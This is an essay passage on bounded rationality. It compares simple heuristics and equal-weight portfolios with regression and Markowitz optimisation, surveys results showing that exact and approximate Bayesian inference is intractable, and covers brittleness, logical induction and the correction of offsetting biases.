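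A university that wants to predict students' grades from test scores, school marks and references can use multiple regression to find the weights that best fit the records of past students. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the American psychologist Robyn Dawes, discusses formulas whose weights are chosen in other ways, which he called improper. He and other researchers had found that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression and sometimes better. When Dawes presented these results at conferences, distinguished members of the audience told him they were impossible.

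The comparison was flawed because researchers fitted regression to half of the data and tested it on the other half, but did not test equal weights in the same way. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. Each task was to judge which of two things ranked higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They tested regression against tallying, which counts the cues favouring each option and picks the option with more. They also tested take-the-best, a rule Gigerenzer and Goldstein had published in 1996.

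Take-the-best considers cues one at a time, starting with the most valid. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers among the pairs for which it gives an answer. If exactly one city in each of 100 pairs has a top-league football team, and that city is the larger in 87 of them, the cue has a validity of 0.87. Someone judging whether Hamburg or Cologne is larger might begin with football and find that both cities have a team, so the cue doesn't help. She then checks whether each city is a state capital. Hamburg is and Cologne is not, so she answers "Hamburg" and ignores everything else she knows. If no cue separates the cities, she guesses. In the 1996 version, a person who has heard of only one of the cities chooses that one without considering any cues.

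Over the 20 data sets, take-the-best was right in about 71% of new comparisons, tallying in 69% and regression in 68%. On the data used for fitting, regression was the most accurate, at 77%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, against 7.7 for the others. Its advantage in accuracy on new comparisons is small, but experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

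The rule also breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that nothing may be infinitely better than anything else, because no number of lesser cues can outweigh the first one that separates the options. The forum post *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* describes how this mattered little in the 1996 study. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated 500 people with varying knowledge of 83 German cities and had them compare all 3,403 pairs. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time and tied for first with a weighted form of tallying. A commenter on the post suspected that the test might favour the rule and wanted to see problems drawn from a plausible real-world distribution. The 20 later data sets partly meet that request, though researchers still chose them.

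In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with more powerful methods, including a neural network and a method that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. However, the test included the cities that the methods had learned from, which favours any method that memorises its data. When Henry Brighton tested all the methods only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

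He also tried a more careful version of the rule, which recalculates each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. The original ranks each cue separately, although a cue may add little once an earlier one has failed to separate the options. The careful version fit known data better, but its accuracy on new cities fell to about the level of the complex methods, because the original had kept variance low by ignoring the connections between cues.

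This advantage depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which neither the original nor the careful version was biased. Each version did better in one of them, and the difference came almost entirely from variance.

### Dividing money equally

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among risky assets to maximise expected utility for an investor who cares about the average return and its variance. No other method can serve this investor better in a small world, where she knows the averages, variances and covariances of the returns. In practice she has to estimate them, and for 25 assets that means 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds.

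DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 models on seven data sets. No model was consistently better than equal division on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation, so a higher ratio means more return for the risk. The certainty-equivalent return is the risk-free return the investor would accept in place of the portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading a strategy requires.

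Besides Markowitz's method with plain estimates, the study tested several models designed to cope with estimation error. Some combined the estimates with a Bayesian prior. Others ignored average returns and minimised the variance, prohibited bets that an asset would fall, or mixed two portfolios. The data were monthly returns on groups of shares, such as American industries or national stock markets. Each month the researchers estimated each model's inputs from the previous ten years of data, then recorded the portfolio's return in the following month. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three data sets, reported in *1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal.

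| Data set | Markowitz's method with hindsight | Markowitz's method with ten years of data | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indices | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

In some of these markets, an investor who knew the returns in advance could have done two or three times as well by optimising as by following the simple rule. With estimates from ten years of data, optimising did worse than the simple rule.

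Small errors are enough to cause this. Suppose two assets both have an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio is half of each. If an investor using Markowitz's method overestimates the first asset's average return by one percentage point, she will put 635% of her money into it, financed by selling the second asset short for 535%. On the industry data, the recommended allocations ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to almost a million per cent. Errors in the data can't affect equal division, because it doesn't use the data.

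DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data Markowitz's method would need. Let S be the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and E that of equal division. If only the average returns are unknown, an investor with N assets and M months of data can expect to do better with equal division when

S² − E² < N/M.

The left side measures the gain from perfect optimisation, and the right side measures the loss from estimation error. For the US stock market they set S at 0.15 and E at 0.12, which makes the left side 0.0081. A portfolio of 25 assets therefore requires 25/0.0081, or about 3,100, months of data. A portfolio of 50 assets requires about 6,200 months, while investors usually have 60 or 120.

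In a popular version of this result, Gigerenzer said that an investor with fifty funds would need about five hundred years of data. Collins quotes him in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and warns that the academic research behind the story is less clear-cut. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the gap between the two Sharpe ratios. If S is 0.40 and E is 0.20, an investor with 25 assets needs only a little over 200 months of data. Some models also did significantly better than equal division on particular data sets, and several did well with only three assets, where there was little to estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues wrote that they were not advocating equal division and wanted it used only as a benchmark.

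Later researchers disagreed about how well the result holds up. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the study had focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They designed optimising strategies that trade less, and these beat equal division in their tests even with high trading costs. In an undated working paper, Bowei Li examined 13 strategies that others had claimed beat equal division. They did better than equal division on one widely used data set of 25 share portfolios, but worse over 6,000 sampled data sets.

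Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the 2009 comparison and found that optimised portfolios did not systematically beat equal division when the estimation period or the holding period was changed. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) examines how many assets to include. In theory, having more assets to choose from can only help an investor, but each added asset brings more quantities to estimate, which hurts performance on new data. An optimising investor may therefore do better by leaving some assets out before calculating anything.

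After these studies, equal division remains a strong benchmark, though good methods sometimes beat it. The studies also show how easily a researcher can find a winning method by testing on one familiar data set, and tests of heuristics have the same problem.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

A Bayesian can describe always guessing 0, which ignores the data, as the result of a prior. Suppose a forecaster starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, with variance v. After n observations, each with variance 4, her best estimate is their average multiplied by v/(v + 4/n). If v is enormous, she has no real opinion beforehand and reports the average. If v is zero, she is certain beforehand and always guesses 0. For values in between, she pulls the average part of the way towards 0. The table shows her expected squared error when the true value is 1 and v is also 1.

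| Observations | Report the average | Always say 0 | Bayesian estimate with v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The intermediate estimate is the most accurate in every row. With four observations it has half the error of either extreme.

Paula Parpart and colleagues made a similar case about real heuristics in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018). They proved that tallying and take-the-best are limits of Bayesian inference as certain priors become infinitely strong. Varying the strength of the prior gives a continuous range of models from ordinary regression to a heuristic. In all their simulations, an intermediate model predicted best. They concluded that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, and that giving information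 less weight is better than ignoring it.

This is a serious objection to one of Gigerenzer's conclusions. Regression corresponds to having almost no prior opinion about the weights, so beating regression shows only that a heuristic can beat a Bayesian who starts with almost no opinion about them. Bayesian statisticians also use bias, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they introduce it deliberately through their priors to improve their predictions.

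The portfolio study partly supports Parpart. Among the strategies an investor could actually have followed, a compromise that minimised variance but guaranteed each asset at least half of its equal share ranked best overall on the Sharpe ratio. Plain equal division ranked first on certainty-equivalent returns. A standard Bayesian method that pulls the estimated average returns towards a common value had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal division on all but one of the reported data sets, because it still relied too heavily on the estimates.

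An intermediate prior therefore has to be suitable. If the forecaster with a single observation sets v at 4, she multiplies the observation by a half, and her expected error is 1.25, which is worse than if she always said 0. The table used a v of 1, which suits a true value 1 away from the prior's centre, but she does not know the true value. Parpart and colleagues also set aside the computation needed to find the Bayesian answer. Their result shows that someone with a suitable prior and unlimited computing power has no reason to throw information away, but it leaves open whether someone with neither should prefer a heuristic to a poorly chosen prior.

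### Knowing which rule fits

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three influences on which heuristic people use. The first is memory. A visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who has heard of Andy Roddick but not Tommy Robredo can bet on the name she knows, while someone who recognises both has to use another rule. At Wimbledon in 2003 and 2005, betting on the recognised player was at least as accurate as the official rankings. The second influence is feedback, because people learn to repeat rules that have worked. The third is the structure of the environment. People tend to have heard of the larger Swiss cities, but recognising a city is almost no help in judging its distance from the centre of the country. In a study by Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition to judge population, and only 54% did so to judge distance.

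Researchers dispute how commonly people use such rules. In one experiment on American cities, some participants had information that conflicted with recognition. Gigerenzer and Brighton reanalysed the answers person by person and concluded that most had followed recognition anyway. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) rejects both the reanalysis and the claim that a majority of people use such heuristics.

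Even if people often pick suitable rules, a reasoner who wants to choose one deliberately has little guidance. Early research suggested that tallying works well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are no more than ten cases per cue, and when the cues are correlated, but later research linked its success to cues that overlap little. Mathematicians have identified environments in which take-the-best is unbiased, but one of the artificial environments in which it did worse than the careful version was of that kind.

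Learning from experience can also take longer than it seems. Ben Newell and David Shanks gave participants 60 trials to learn the order of four cues with validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, and only three of the 16 then looked them up in that order. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that discovering that the third cue is better than the fourth would take at least 100 trials, but even this is optimistic. If the two cues succeed and fail independently, someone who tries each of them 100 times will find the worse one ahead about 40% of the time, and would need over 10,000 trials to get the order right with 95% confidence. Take-the-best requires an order of validity, so a beginner who tries to use it also faces an estimation problem.

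The exact order of the cues may not matter much. In the simulation with German cities, a version that checked them in random order was right 64.5% of the time, only 1.3 points less than take-the-best. But it still relied on the knowledge that a football team is a sign of a large city. Dawes likewise thought that the skill in using equal weights lay in choosing the variables. Much of these rules' accuracy comes from knowledge someone has before the calculation starts, which a Bayesian would put into a prior.

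A reasoner can also choose a rule by its record, but then she is predicting its future success from a limited sample, so her choice is subject to the same kinds of error. Choosing by record works best where similar problems recur often. Experienced retail managers treat a customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive, and in one study this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a much more complex statistical model. A manager with thousands of customers can check within a year or two whether the rule works for her shop. An investor dividing up a pension has far fewer chances to compare rules, and the market may have changed before she learns which is better.

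## Whether a limited reasoner can approximate the ideal at all

Parpart and her colleagues compared heuristics with Bayesian answers that a computer had already worked out. A reasoner who has to work out such answers herself cannot always save effort by settling for rough ones, because for many problems a roughly correct answer is as hard to guarantee as an exact one.

### What makes a problem NP-hard

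Suppose a host must choose which of 30 people to invite to dinner, subject to conditions such as "invite Ann or Ben, or leave out Carl". Anyone can check a proposed guest list against the conditions in a few minutes. Finding a list that meets them all may be much harder, because there are 2^30 possible lists, about a billion, and each extra person doubles the number. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

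A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. The host's problem is NP-hard, and lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe it under its usual name, 3SAT. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, although this hasn't been proved. NP-hardness concerns methods that must work in every case, so many particular cases may still be easy.

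### Exact and approximate probabilities

A Bayesian network needs far fewer numbers than a full probability distribution. In the network, each variable has a node, arrows from the variables that directly influence it, and a table of how probable its values are given the values of those variables. If each of 300 yes/no propositions depends directly on at most three others, the reasoner stores at most 300 × 2³ = 2,400 numbers instead of about 2 × 10^90.

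However, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that using those numbers to compute exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. The dinner problem shows why, because it can be written as such a network. A fair coin decides whether each person is invited. Each condition has a node that is true exactly when the coins satisfy it, and a final node is true exactly when every condition holds. The final node's probability is the number of acceptable guest lists divided by 2^30. This is zero if no acceptable list exists and at least one in about a billion otherwise, so anyone who could compute it would know whether one exists.

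In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximating probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard too. Their result covers two kinds of approximation, which Huggins (2013) defines in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. If the true probability is p, a relative approximation must lie between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε), while an absolute approximation must lie between p − ε and p + ε. For a true probability of 0.6, a relative approximation with ε = 0.5 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, and an absolute one with ε = 0.1 can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

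The host's network rules out a quick relative approximation, however large ε is. Such an approximation must return zero if p is zero and only then, so even a very loose one would reveal whether an acceptable list exists. Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that deciding whether a probability is above zero is NP-hard.

An absolute approximation would not help the host so far, because 0 is very close to one in a billion. But suppose she also tosses 40 extra coins, and a truthful friend reports that either the guest list meets every condition or all 40 coins landed heads. If no acceptable list exists, the probability that her list is acceptable is 0. If at least one exists, the probability is above 0.999, because a random list is at least 1,024 times as likely to be acceptable as all 40 coins are to land heads. An estimate within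 0.49 of the truth would distinguish these cases.

With more extra coins, the same argument would work for any fixed error below 0.5. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* also states that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability given evidence with an absolute error of less than 0.5. Answering 0.5 to every question already guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so no quick method can guarantee a smaller error than this in the worst case.

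Under an assumption that most computer scientists accept, Dagum and Luby also ruled out fast random-sampling methods that only need to succeed with high probability. A simple sampler for the dinner problem would toss all the coins repeatedly and keep only the results that fit the friend's report. If just one guest list is acceptable, it would keep about one result in a billion. The driver described by Vul and colleagues could decide well with a single sample from the right distribution, but obtaining that sample may be the hard part.

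Even measuring how far one is from coherence can be intractable. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) studies networks of conditional probabilities that may contradict one another. Determining whether any coherent distribution fits them all is NP-hard. Calculating how inconsistent they are, even approximately, is at least as hard as counting the acceptable guest lists. This measure of inconsistency differs from Staffel's, but the result suggests that someone with many connected opinions may be unable to tell whether a change has brought her closer to coherence.

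### Answers that are nearly as probable and answers that are nearly the same

Psychologists who build Bayesian models often answer the objection that the calculations are intractable by proposing that the mind only approximates them. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij accept that minds probably use quick and rough methods, but argue that this does not make the models tractable, because approximating an intractable Bayesian calculation is often intractable too.

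Kwisthout and colleagues use the example of searching for the most probable explanation. Given some observations, the reasoner must decide whether each of several hypotheses is true, choosing the most probable combination of answers. Finding that combination is NP-hard. So is finding one with close to the highest probability, or one whose probability reaches a fixed level, however low. They argue that modellers' own programs, which may lead modellers to doubt these results, run fast and perform well only on a limited range of problems, while the models they are meant to approximate cover many more.

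These results assume that a good approximation is one with a high probability. We might instead want an answer that resembles the best one. Suppose a detective is investigating three suspects who usually work together, and her evidence supports the following probabilities.

| Who took part | Probability | Suspects on whom it agrees with the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.45 | 3 |
| None of them | 0.43 | 0 |
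| A particular two, and not the third | 0.02 for each pair | 2 |
| A particular one, and not the others | 0.02 for each suspect | 1 |

"None of them" is almost as probable as the best answer but differs from it on every suspect, while "only the first two" is similar to the best answer but has a probability of just 0.02. The better substitute depends on what the detective needs. If she is rewarded only for naming exactly the right group, she should prefer "none of them". If she is rewarded for each suspect she judges correctly, "only the first two" is slightly better. Each suspect took part with probability 0.51, so it gets 1.51 suspects right on average, compared with 1.47 for "none of them".

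In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout (2015) distinguishes value-approximation, where an answer is close to the best one in probability, from structure-approximation, where it is close in content. Both are intractable in general, so the detective cannot avoid the difficulty by choosing a different sense of "close". Unless every problem in NP has a quick solution, no quick method can guarantee an answer that agrees with the best one about even a single variable. Kwisthout proves a similar result for finding one of the m most probable answers, for any fixed m.

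### When inference is feasible

All these results concern the worst case. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) acknowledges them and argues that research on faster methods is still worthwhile, because a reasoner can often simplify the particular problem she faces.

Inference is feasible in networks with low treewidth, a measure of how entangled the variables are. If every variable has at most one direct influence, the treewidth is at most 1, however many variables there are. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that the time for exact inference grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the size of the network. With 300 yes/no variables and a treewidth of 3, the standard method needs no more than about 300 tables of 16 entries, but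 with a treewidth of 40, a single table can have two trillion entries.

They also proved that, if 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, no method that accepts every network can be quick on those with high treewidth. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) shows that for networks that mix yes/no variables with continuous quantities, it is NP-hard to guarantee an absolute error below 0.5, even when the networks have a simple, tree-like shape.

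Uncertainty can make approximation easier. The probability that the mechanic's warning light comes on changes by a factor of 9 depending on the state of the pump. In the host's network, a condition is certain to hold under some guest lists and certain to fail under others, so no finite factor describes the change. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, identified such extreme probabilities as a source of the hardness. They devised a random sampling method that quickly gives a relative approximation when the largest of these factors remains moderate as the network grows. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of near-certainty. This is a problem for a reasoner whose beliefs include logic and arithmetic, which connect propositions with certainty.

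The best explanation is also easier to find when it is much more probable than the others. Kwisthout showed that, for a suitably constrained version of the problem, random sampling can then find it efficiently even when treewidth is high. If the detective's best answer had a probability of 0.9, she would probably draw it on her first try. If the top two answers had probabilities of 0.45 and 0.43, she would need about 6,000 samples to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly, although choosing the wrong one would hardly matter if she cared only about value.

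Kwisthout and colleagues recommend that modellers state which restrictions hold for the problems people face, then prove that those restrictions make the calculation tractable. The advice to approximate Bayesian reasoning as closely as possible needs similar treatment. A mechanic considering a dozen loosely connected faults can probably follow it, but nobody has shown that a person could follow it for all her opinions at once.

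### Whether approximation makes a mind rational

People may still use methods that statisticians describe as approximations to Bayesian inference. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023), Levy argues that a model based on such methods cannot show that the mind is rational by Bayesian standards, even if it predicts people's behaviour perfectly. Those standards require exact coherence, and an approximation can fall far short of it.

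His main example is how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In a model by Peter Battaglia and colleagues, a person runs a few rough mental simulations of the tower, with some uncertainty about the bricks' positions, and counts how often it falls. People's answers were consistent with three to seven simulations. A person who runs five simulations of a tower with a 0.6 chance of falling will often estimate a probability of 0.4 or 0.8.

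Such a reasoner can easily become incoherent. Suppose the chance that the tower will fall with the red bricks in front is 0.5. If she estimates this from five fresh simulations, then about 26% of the time she will judge it more probable than the tower falling at all. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found in 2020 that people make it in such tasks. Defenders of the simulation model responded that people sometimes simulate only part of the scene to save effort. Levy points out that this may explain the fallacy but doesn't make it rational.

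Levy considers the reply that people are at least approximately Bayesian. A physicist who uses a simulation to approximate an orbit deliberately accepts a less accurate answer to save computation, and she knows how to get as close as she likes to the true one. But the people in these models usually aren't trying to approximate anything, and they usually take far too few samples to get close. The models use a method that physicists and engineers use for approximation, and Levy suspects that people who give this reply mistake that feature of the models for a feature of the mind.

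This is a good objection to inferring approximate rationality from the name of the method. But one can also measure how far a person's credences are from coherence, as De Bona and Staffel do. On this measure, a person who rates the conjunction 0.02 too high is much closer to coherence than one who rates it 0.3 too high, whatever process produced their estimates. Whether people are approximately coherent in this sense is an empirical question that a sampling model could help answer.

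Levy also considers the reply that people are rational given their limited resources. He regards this as a change of subject, because the best use of limited resources depends on a person's goals. Resource rationality therefore concerns means and ends, whereas Bayesian updating is a standard for responding to evidence. He would keep this demanding standard at least for science, and he doubts that we should replace it elsewhere. Thorstad, who is inclined to recognise only a bounded kind of rationality, would disagree.

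### Whether small errors stay small

Even a reasoner who could do every calculation exactly would have to start from credences that are slightly wrong. Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan showed in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015) that such errors can grow without limit when the prior is spread over possible distributions of the data and the data come from a continuous range. Under these conditions, two people with extremely similar priors can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions, and a slight change to almost any prior can produce almost any desired conclusion.

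A simple case shows the mechanism behind their general theorems. Two chemists want to know whether a sample is substance A or substance B, and each starts out considering the two equally likely. Their instrument gives readings x between 0 and 1. In the first chemist's model, the readings have probability density 2x if the sample is A and 2(1 − x) if it is B. A reading of 0.75 is three times as likely for A as for B, so her credence in A rises to 0.75.

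The second chemist uses the same model with one change. She thinks the instrument never gives a reading within half a millionth of 0.75 when the sample is A, and she spreads the missing probability over the other readings. Her predictions about A differ from her colleague's by only 1.5 parts in a million. But if the instrument reads 0.750000, she concludes that the sample cannot be A. No later reading can change her mind, because Bayesian updating never raises a credence from zero.

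This depends on the precision of the instrument. If it reported readings only to within a tenth, the same change would lower the credence in A from 0.75 to about 0.749998. In general, suppose two people's credences differ by at most δ on every proposition, including those about the evidence. After they learn some evidence E, their credences can differ by at most

δ / P(E),

where P(E) is the credence that either of them gave to the evidence beforehand. The bound is useful when the evidence was fairly likely. It is useless when the evidence is so detailed that any particular result was extremely improbable, as with a reading to six decimal places or a long series of observations. Owhadi and his colleagues likewise report that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes.

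The errors are also more predictable if we measure them as proportions. If a mechanic's prior odds are 10% too high, they will stay 10% too high after any amount of evidence, provided her likelihood ratios are right. If each likelihood ratio is 1% too high, then after 100 observations her odds will be too high by a factor of about 2.7. The chemists' models are close when we measure the total probability on which they differ, but their predictions for a reading of 0.75 differ by more than any finite factor.

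Björn Sprungk proved more general stability results in 2020. If the likelihoods are bounded, sufficiently small changes to the prior produce proportionately small changes in the conclusion, by several common measures of distance. These results hold for a fixed set of data, and they suggest that conclusions become more sensitive to the prior as the data become more informative. They are therefore compatible with brittleness, which arises when the data are very precise relative to the size of the change.

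Other theorems concern reasoners whose models are all wrong. According to a 2021 survey of the Bayesian approach from the University of Cambridge, such a reasoner's credences will still concentrate on the true value of the quantity she wants to know under some conditions. Priors matter in problems with very many variables, according to the survey. For instance, the Bayesian answer for neural networks can give worse predictions than a deliberately altered version of it, and a standard choice of prior seems to be part of the reason.

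Owhadi and his colleagues describe what a reasoner would conclude from the worst prior close to her own. Her ordinary mistakes are unlikely to leave a gap in her model at exactly the reading she later sees. But a small total error in her credences can still lead to a large error in her conclusions, so she needs some reason to think her mistakes are harmless.

### Searching through small models

Some theorists ask how well a limited reasoner could do with what she can compute. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, imagines a forecaster with a list of possible models who can work with only two of them at a time. Ideally, she would average the forecasts of all the models, weighting each by the model's probability given the data so far, but she cannot compute this average.

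Instead of computing the ideal average over all models, a limited reasoner can forecast with her current model and pick another at random for comparison. For each of the two, she multiplies its prior probability by the probability it gave to all the past data. She keeps whichever scores higher, then picks a new rival. If one of the models is correct and she is certain to return to every model again and again, her forecasts will eventually match those of the ideal average, even though the chance of picking the correct model on any one occasion can be tiny.

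The forecaster must remember all her past data to score each new rival, so Laskey also considers one who compares models only on data collected after the rival appears. This forecaster never settles permanently on the correct model, because a run of misleading data can always make her abandon it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and she compares the correct model with one that says 50%. The wrong model will score better in about 40% of trials of 20 tosses, 18% of trials of 100 and 1% of trials of 500. Longer trials make this mistake rarer, but they also delay her replacing a bad model.

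The forecaster also needs a correct model on her list. If the list has none, the version with full memory settles on the model with the best average logarithmic score, provided those averages converge. Laskey acknowledges that real forecasters cannot wait forever and that her theorems don't cover short-term performance. If the list has 1,000 models and the forecaster picks one at random each day, she will wait an average of 1,000 days before considering the right one. Good short-term forecasts require a way to use the current model's failures to choose what to try next.

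### Standards that a computable reasoner can meet

Laskey's forecaster still has to compute what each model predicts, so her method doesn't help Savage's bettor, who is uncertain about a digit of π. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for credences about mathematical claims that does not require logical omniscience. As in the Dutch book argument, they treat a credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The reasoner revises her prices each day as she proves more theorems, and traders can buy and sell tickets at those prices.

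Garrabrant and his colleagues ask for less than complete protection from Dutch books. Their standard requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy be able to make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited loss. It does not count a trader who could profit only by computing remote digits of π and who computes them too slowly to use them. If no efficient strategy can predict the digits, the standard therefore permits a credence of about 0.1 in each possible value of a digit, and in the long run requires it.

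Garrabrant and his colleagues described an algorithm that meets this standard. They proved that any reasoner who meets the standard will have coherent credences in the limit, and will learn to give high credence to theorems that follow an efficiently recognisable pattern, often long before she could prove them. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the reasoner's credences on any particular day may be badly incoherent.

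*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea to choice. Its agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and estimates the reward she will get from each. She also has a set of hypotheses, which are efficient rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. Her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must also keep testing it by following its recommendations, and may go on rejecting it only if its results fall further and further short of its promises.

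Suppose she can choose each day between a known payment and a ticket that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount. Following it always earns that amount, so eventually she can no longer expect less. Another recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis also does at least as well as it promises. Similar hypotheses promise amounts ever closer to 0.5, so she must come to expect at least the larger of 0.5 and the payment. Since her estimates must not be too high, she has to earn that much on average. She can do so only by almost always taking the ticket when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above.

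The theory also covers choices that depend on a prediction of what the agent will choose. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 only if her decision procedure would choose the first. A deterministic agent who knew everything about her own choice would have a reason to choose differently, which is a contradiction. An agent who meets the two requirements learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

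Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can meet their standard, but it needs slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. In their construction, the hypotheses bid to make each decision. The winner pays what it promised and keeps the reward, and every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round so that it gets further chances. In their example, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The tenth hypothesis would then need about 10^43 rounds to receive a total of 1 from its allowance, although it could earn more by winning bids, and another allowance might work faster.

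A bounded-optimal program, in Russell and Subramanian's sense, is usually very hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues can build agents that meet their standard, but the standard guarantees sensible behaviour only in the limit. They argue that no theory could specify how a reasoner should best use ten hours of computing on any problem she might face. An agent who chose at random for her first million decisions could still meet their standard, so it offers no guidance to a person with only one decision to make.

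## Whether a partial step towards the ideal is an improvement

Someone who cannot carry out the whole ideal procedure may still be able to correct one part of her reasoning. Suppose the mechanic with the warning light overestimates how common pump faults are and underestimates how much the light reveals. The true prior odds are 1:9 and the true likelihood ratio is 9, so her credence in a fault should be 0.5 when the light comes on. She uses prior odds of 1:3 and a likelihood ratio of 3, which also give even odds, so her errors cancel and she has the right credence. Learning only the true likelihood ratio would raise her credence to 0.75, and learning only the true prior odds would lower it to 0.25.

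When the light stays off, her errors do not cancel, because both make her credence too high. Her prior odds of a fault are too high, and she lowers them too little. She believes that the light comes on for 75% of faulty pumps and 25% of sound ones, instead of 90% and 10%, so she divides the odds by 3 instead of 9. The table shows her credence in each case and its average squared distance from the correct credence, given that the light comes on for 18% of pumps.

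| What she has right | Credence if the light is on | Credence if the light is off | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| Only the likelihood ratio | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| Only the prior odds | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0 |

Either correction improves her credence for most pumps but worsens it so much for the rest that her average error nearly doubles. Whether she loses money as a result depends on the decision. If a new pump costs €200 and a failure on the road costs €1,000, as before, the threshold for replacing a pump is a credence of 0.2, and every row of the table leads to the same choices. If a new pump costs €300, a mechanic who has corrected only her prior odds won't replace pumps that have an even chance of failing, and will lose an average of €200 on each.

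### Biases that offset one another

The economist Gregory Besharov studied the same problem in decision-making in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases* (2004). Besharov imagines an overconfident friend who keeps overestimating his exam results and business prospects. Making the friend more realistic, though it seems kind, could leave him worse off if he has other biases. In Besharov's model, a person decides how much effort to put into a project whose benefits come later. He overestimates what his effort will achieve, gives too little weight to the future, and feels regret or satisfaction about the effort itself.

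A simplified version without regret shows how the first two can offset each other. Suppose each unit of effort brings a benefit of 1 later, and an effort of e brings a loss of e²/2 now. The net benefit is e − e²/2, which peaks at 0.5 when effort is 1. A person who gives later benefits only half their proper weight will choose an effort of 0.5, for a net benefit of 0.375. If he also believes that his effort is twice as effective as it is, he will choose 1 and gain the full 0.5. Curing his overconfidence would therefore reduce his net benefit by a quarter. It would help only if he overestimated his effectiveness by more than a factor of three, because his effort would then exceed 1.5 and his net benefit would be below 0.375.

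Besharov concludes that even correcting every known bias may do harm if others remain unknown. He also points out that biases do not prove that decisions are bad, because many combinations of them lead to the right level of effort. But a combination that suits one kind of decision may not suit another. If the benefit arrives immediately, impatience does not affect the choice, and the overconfident person chooses an effort of 2 and gains nothing. In that case, his friend would help him by correcting him.

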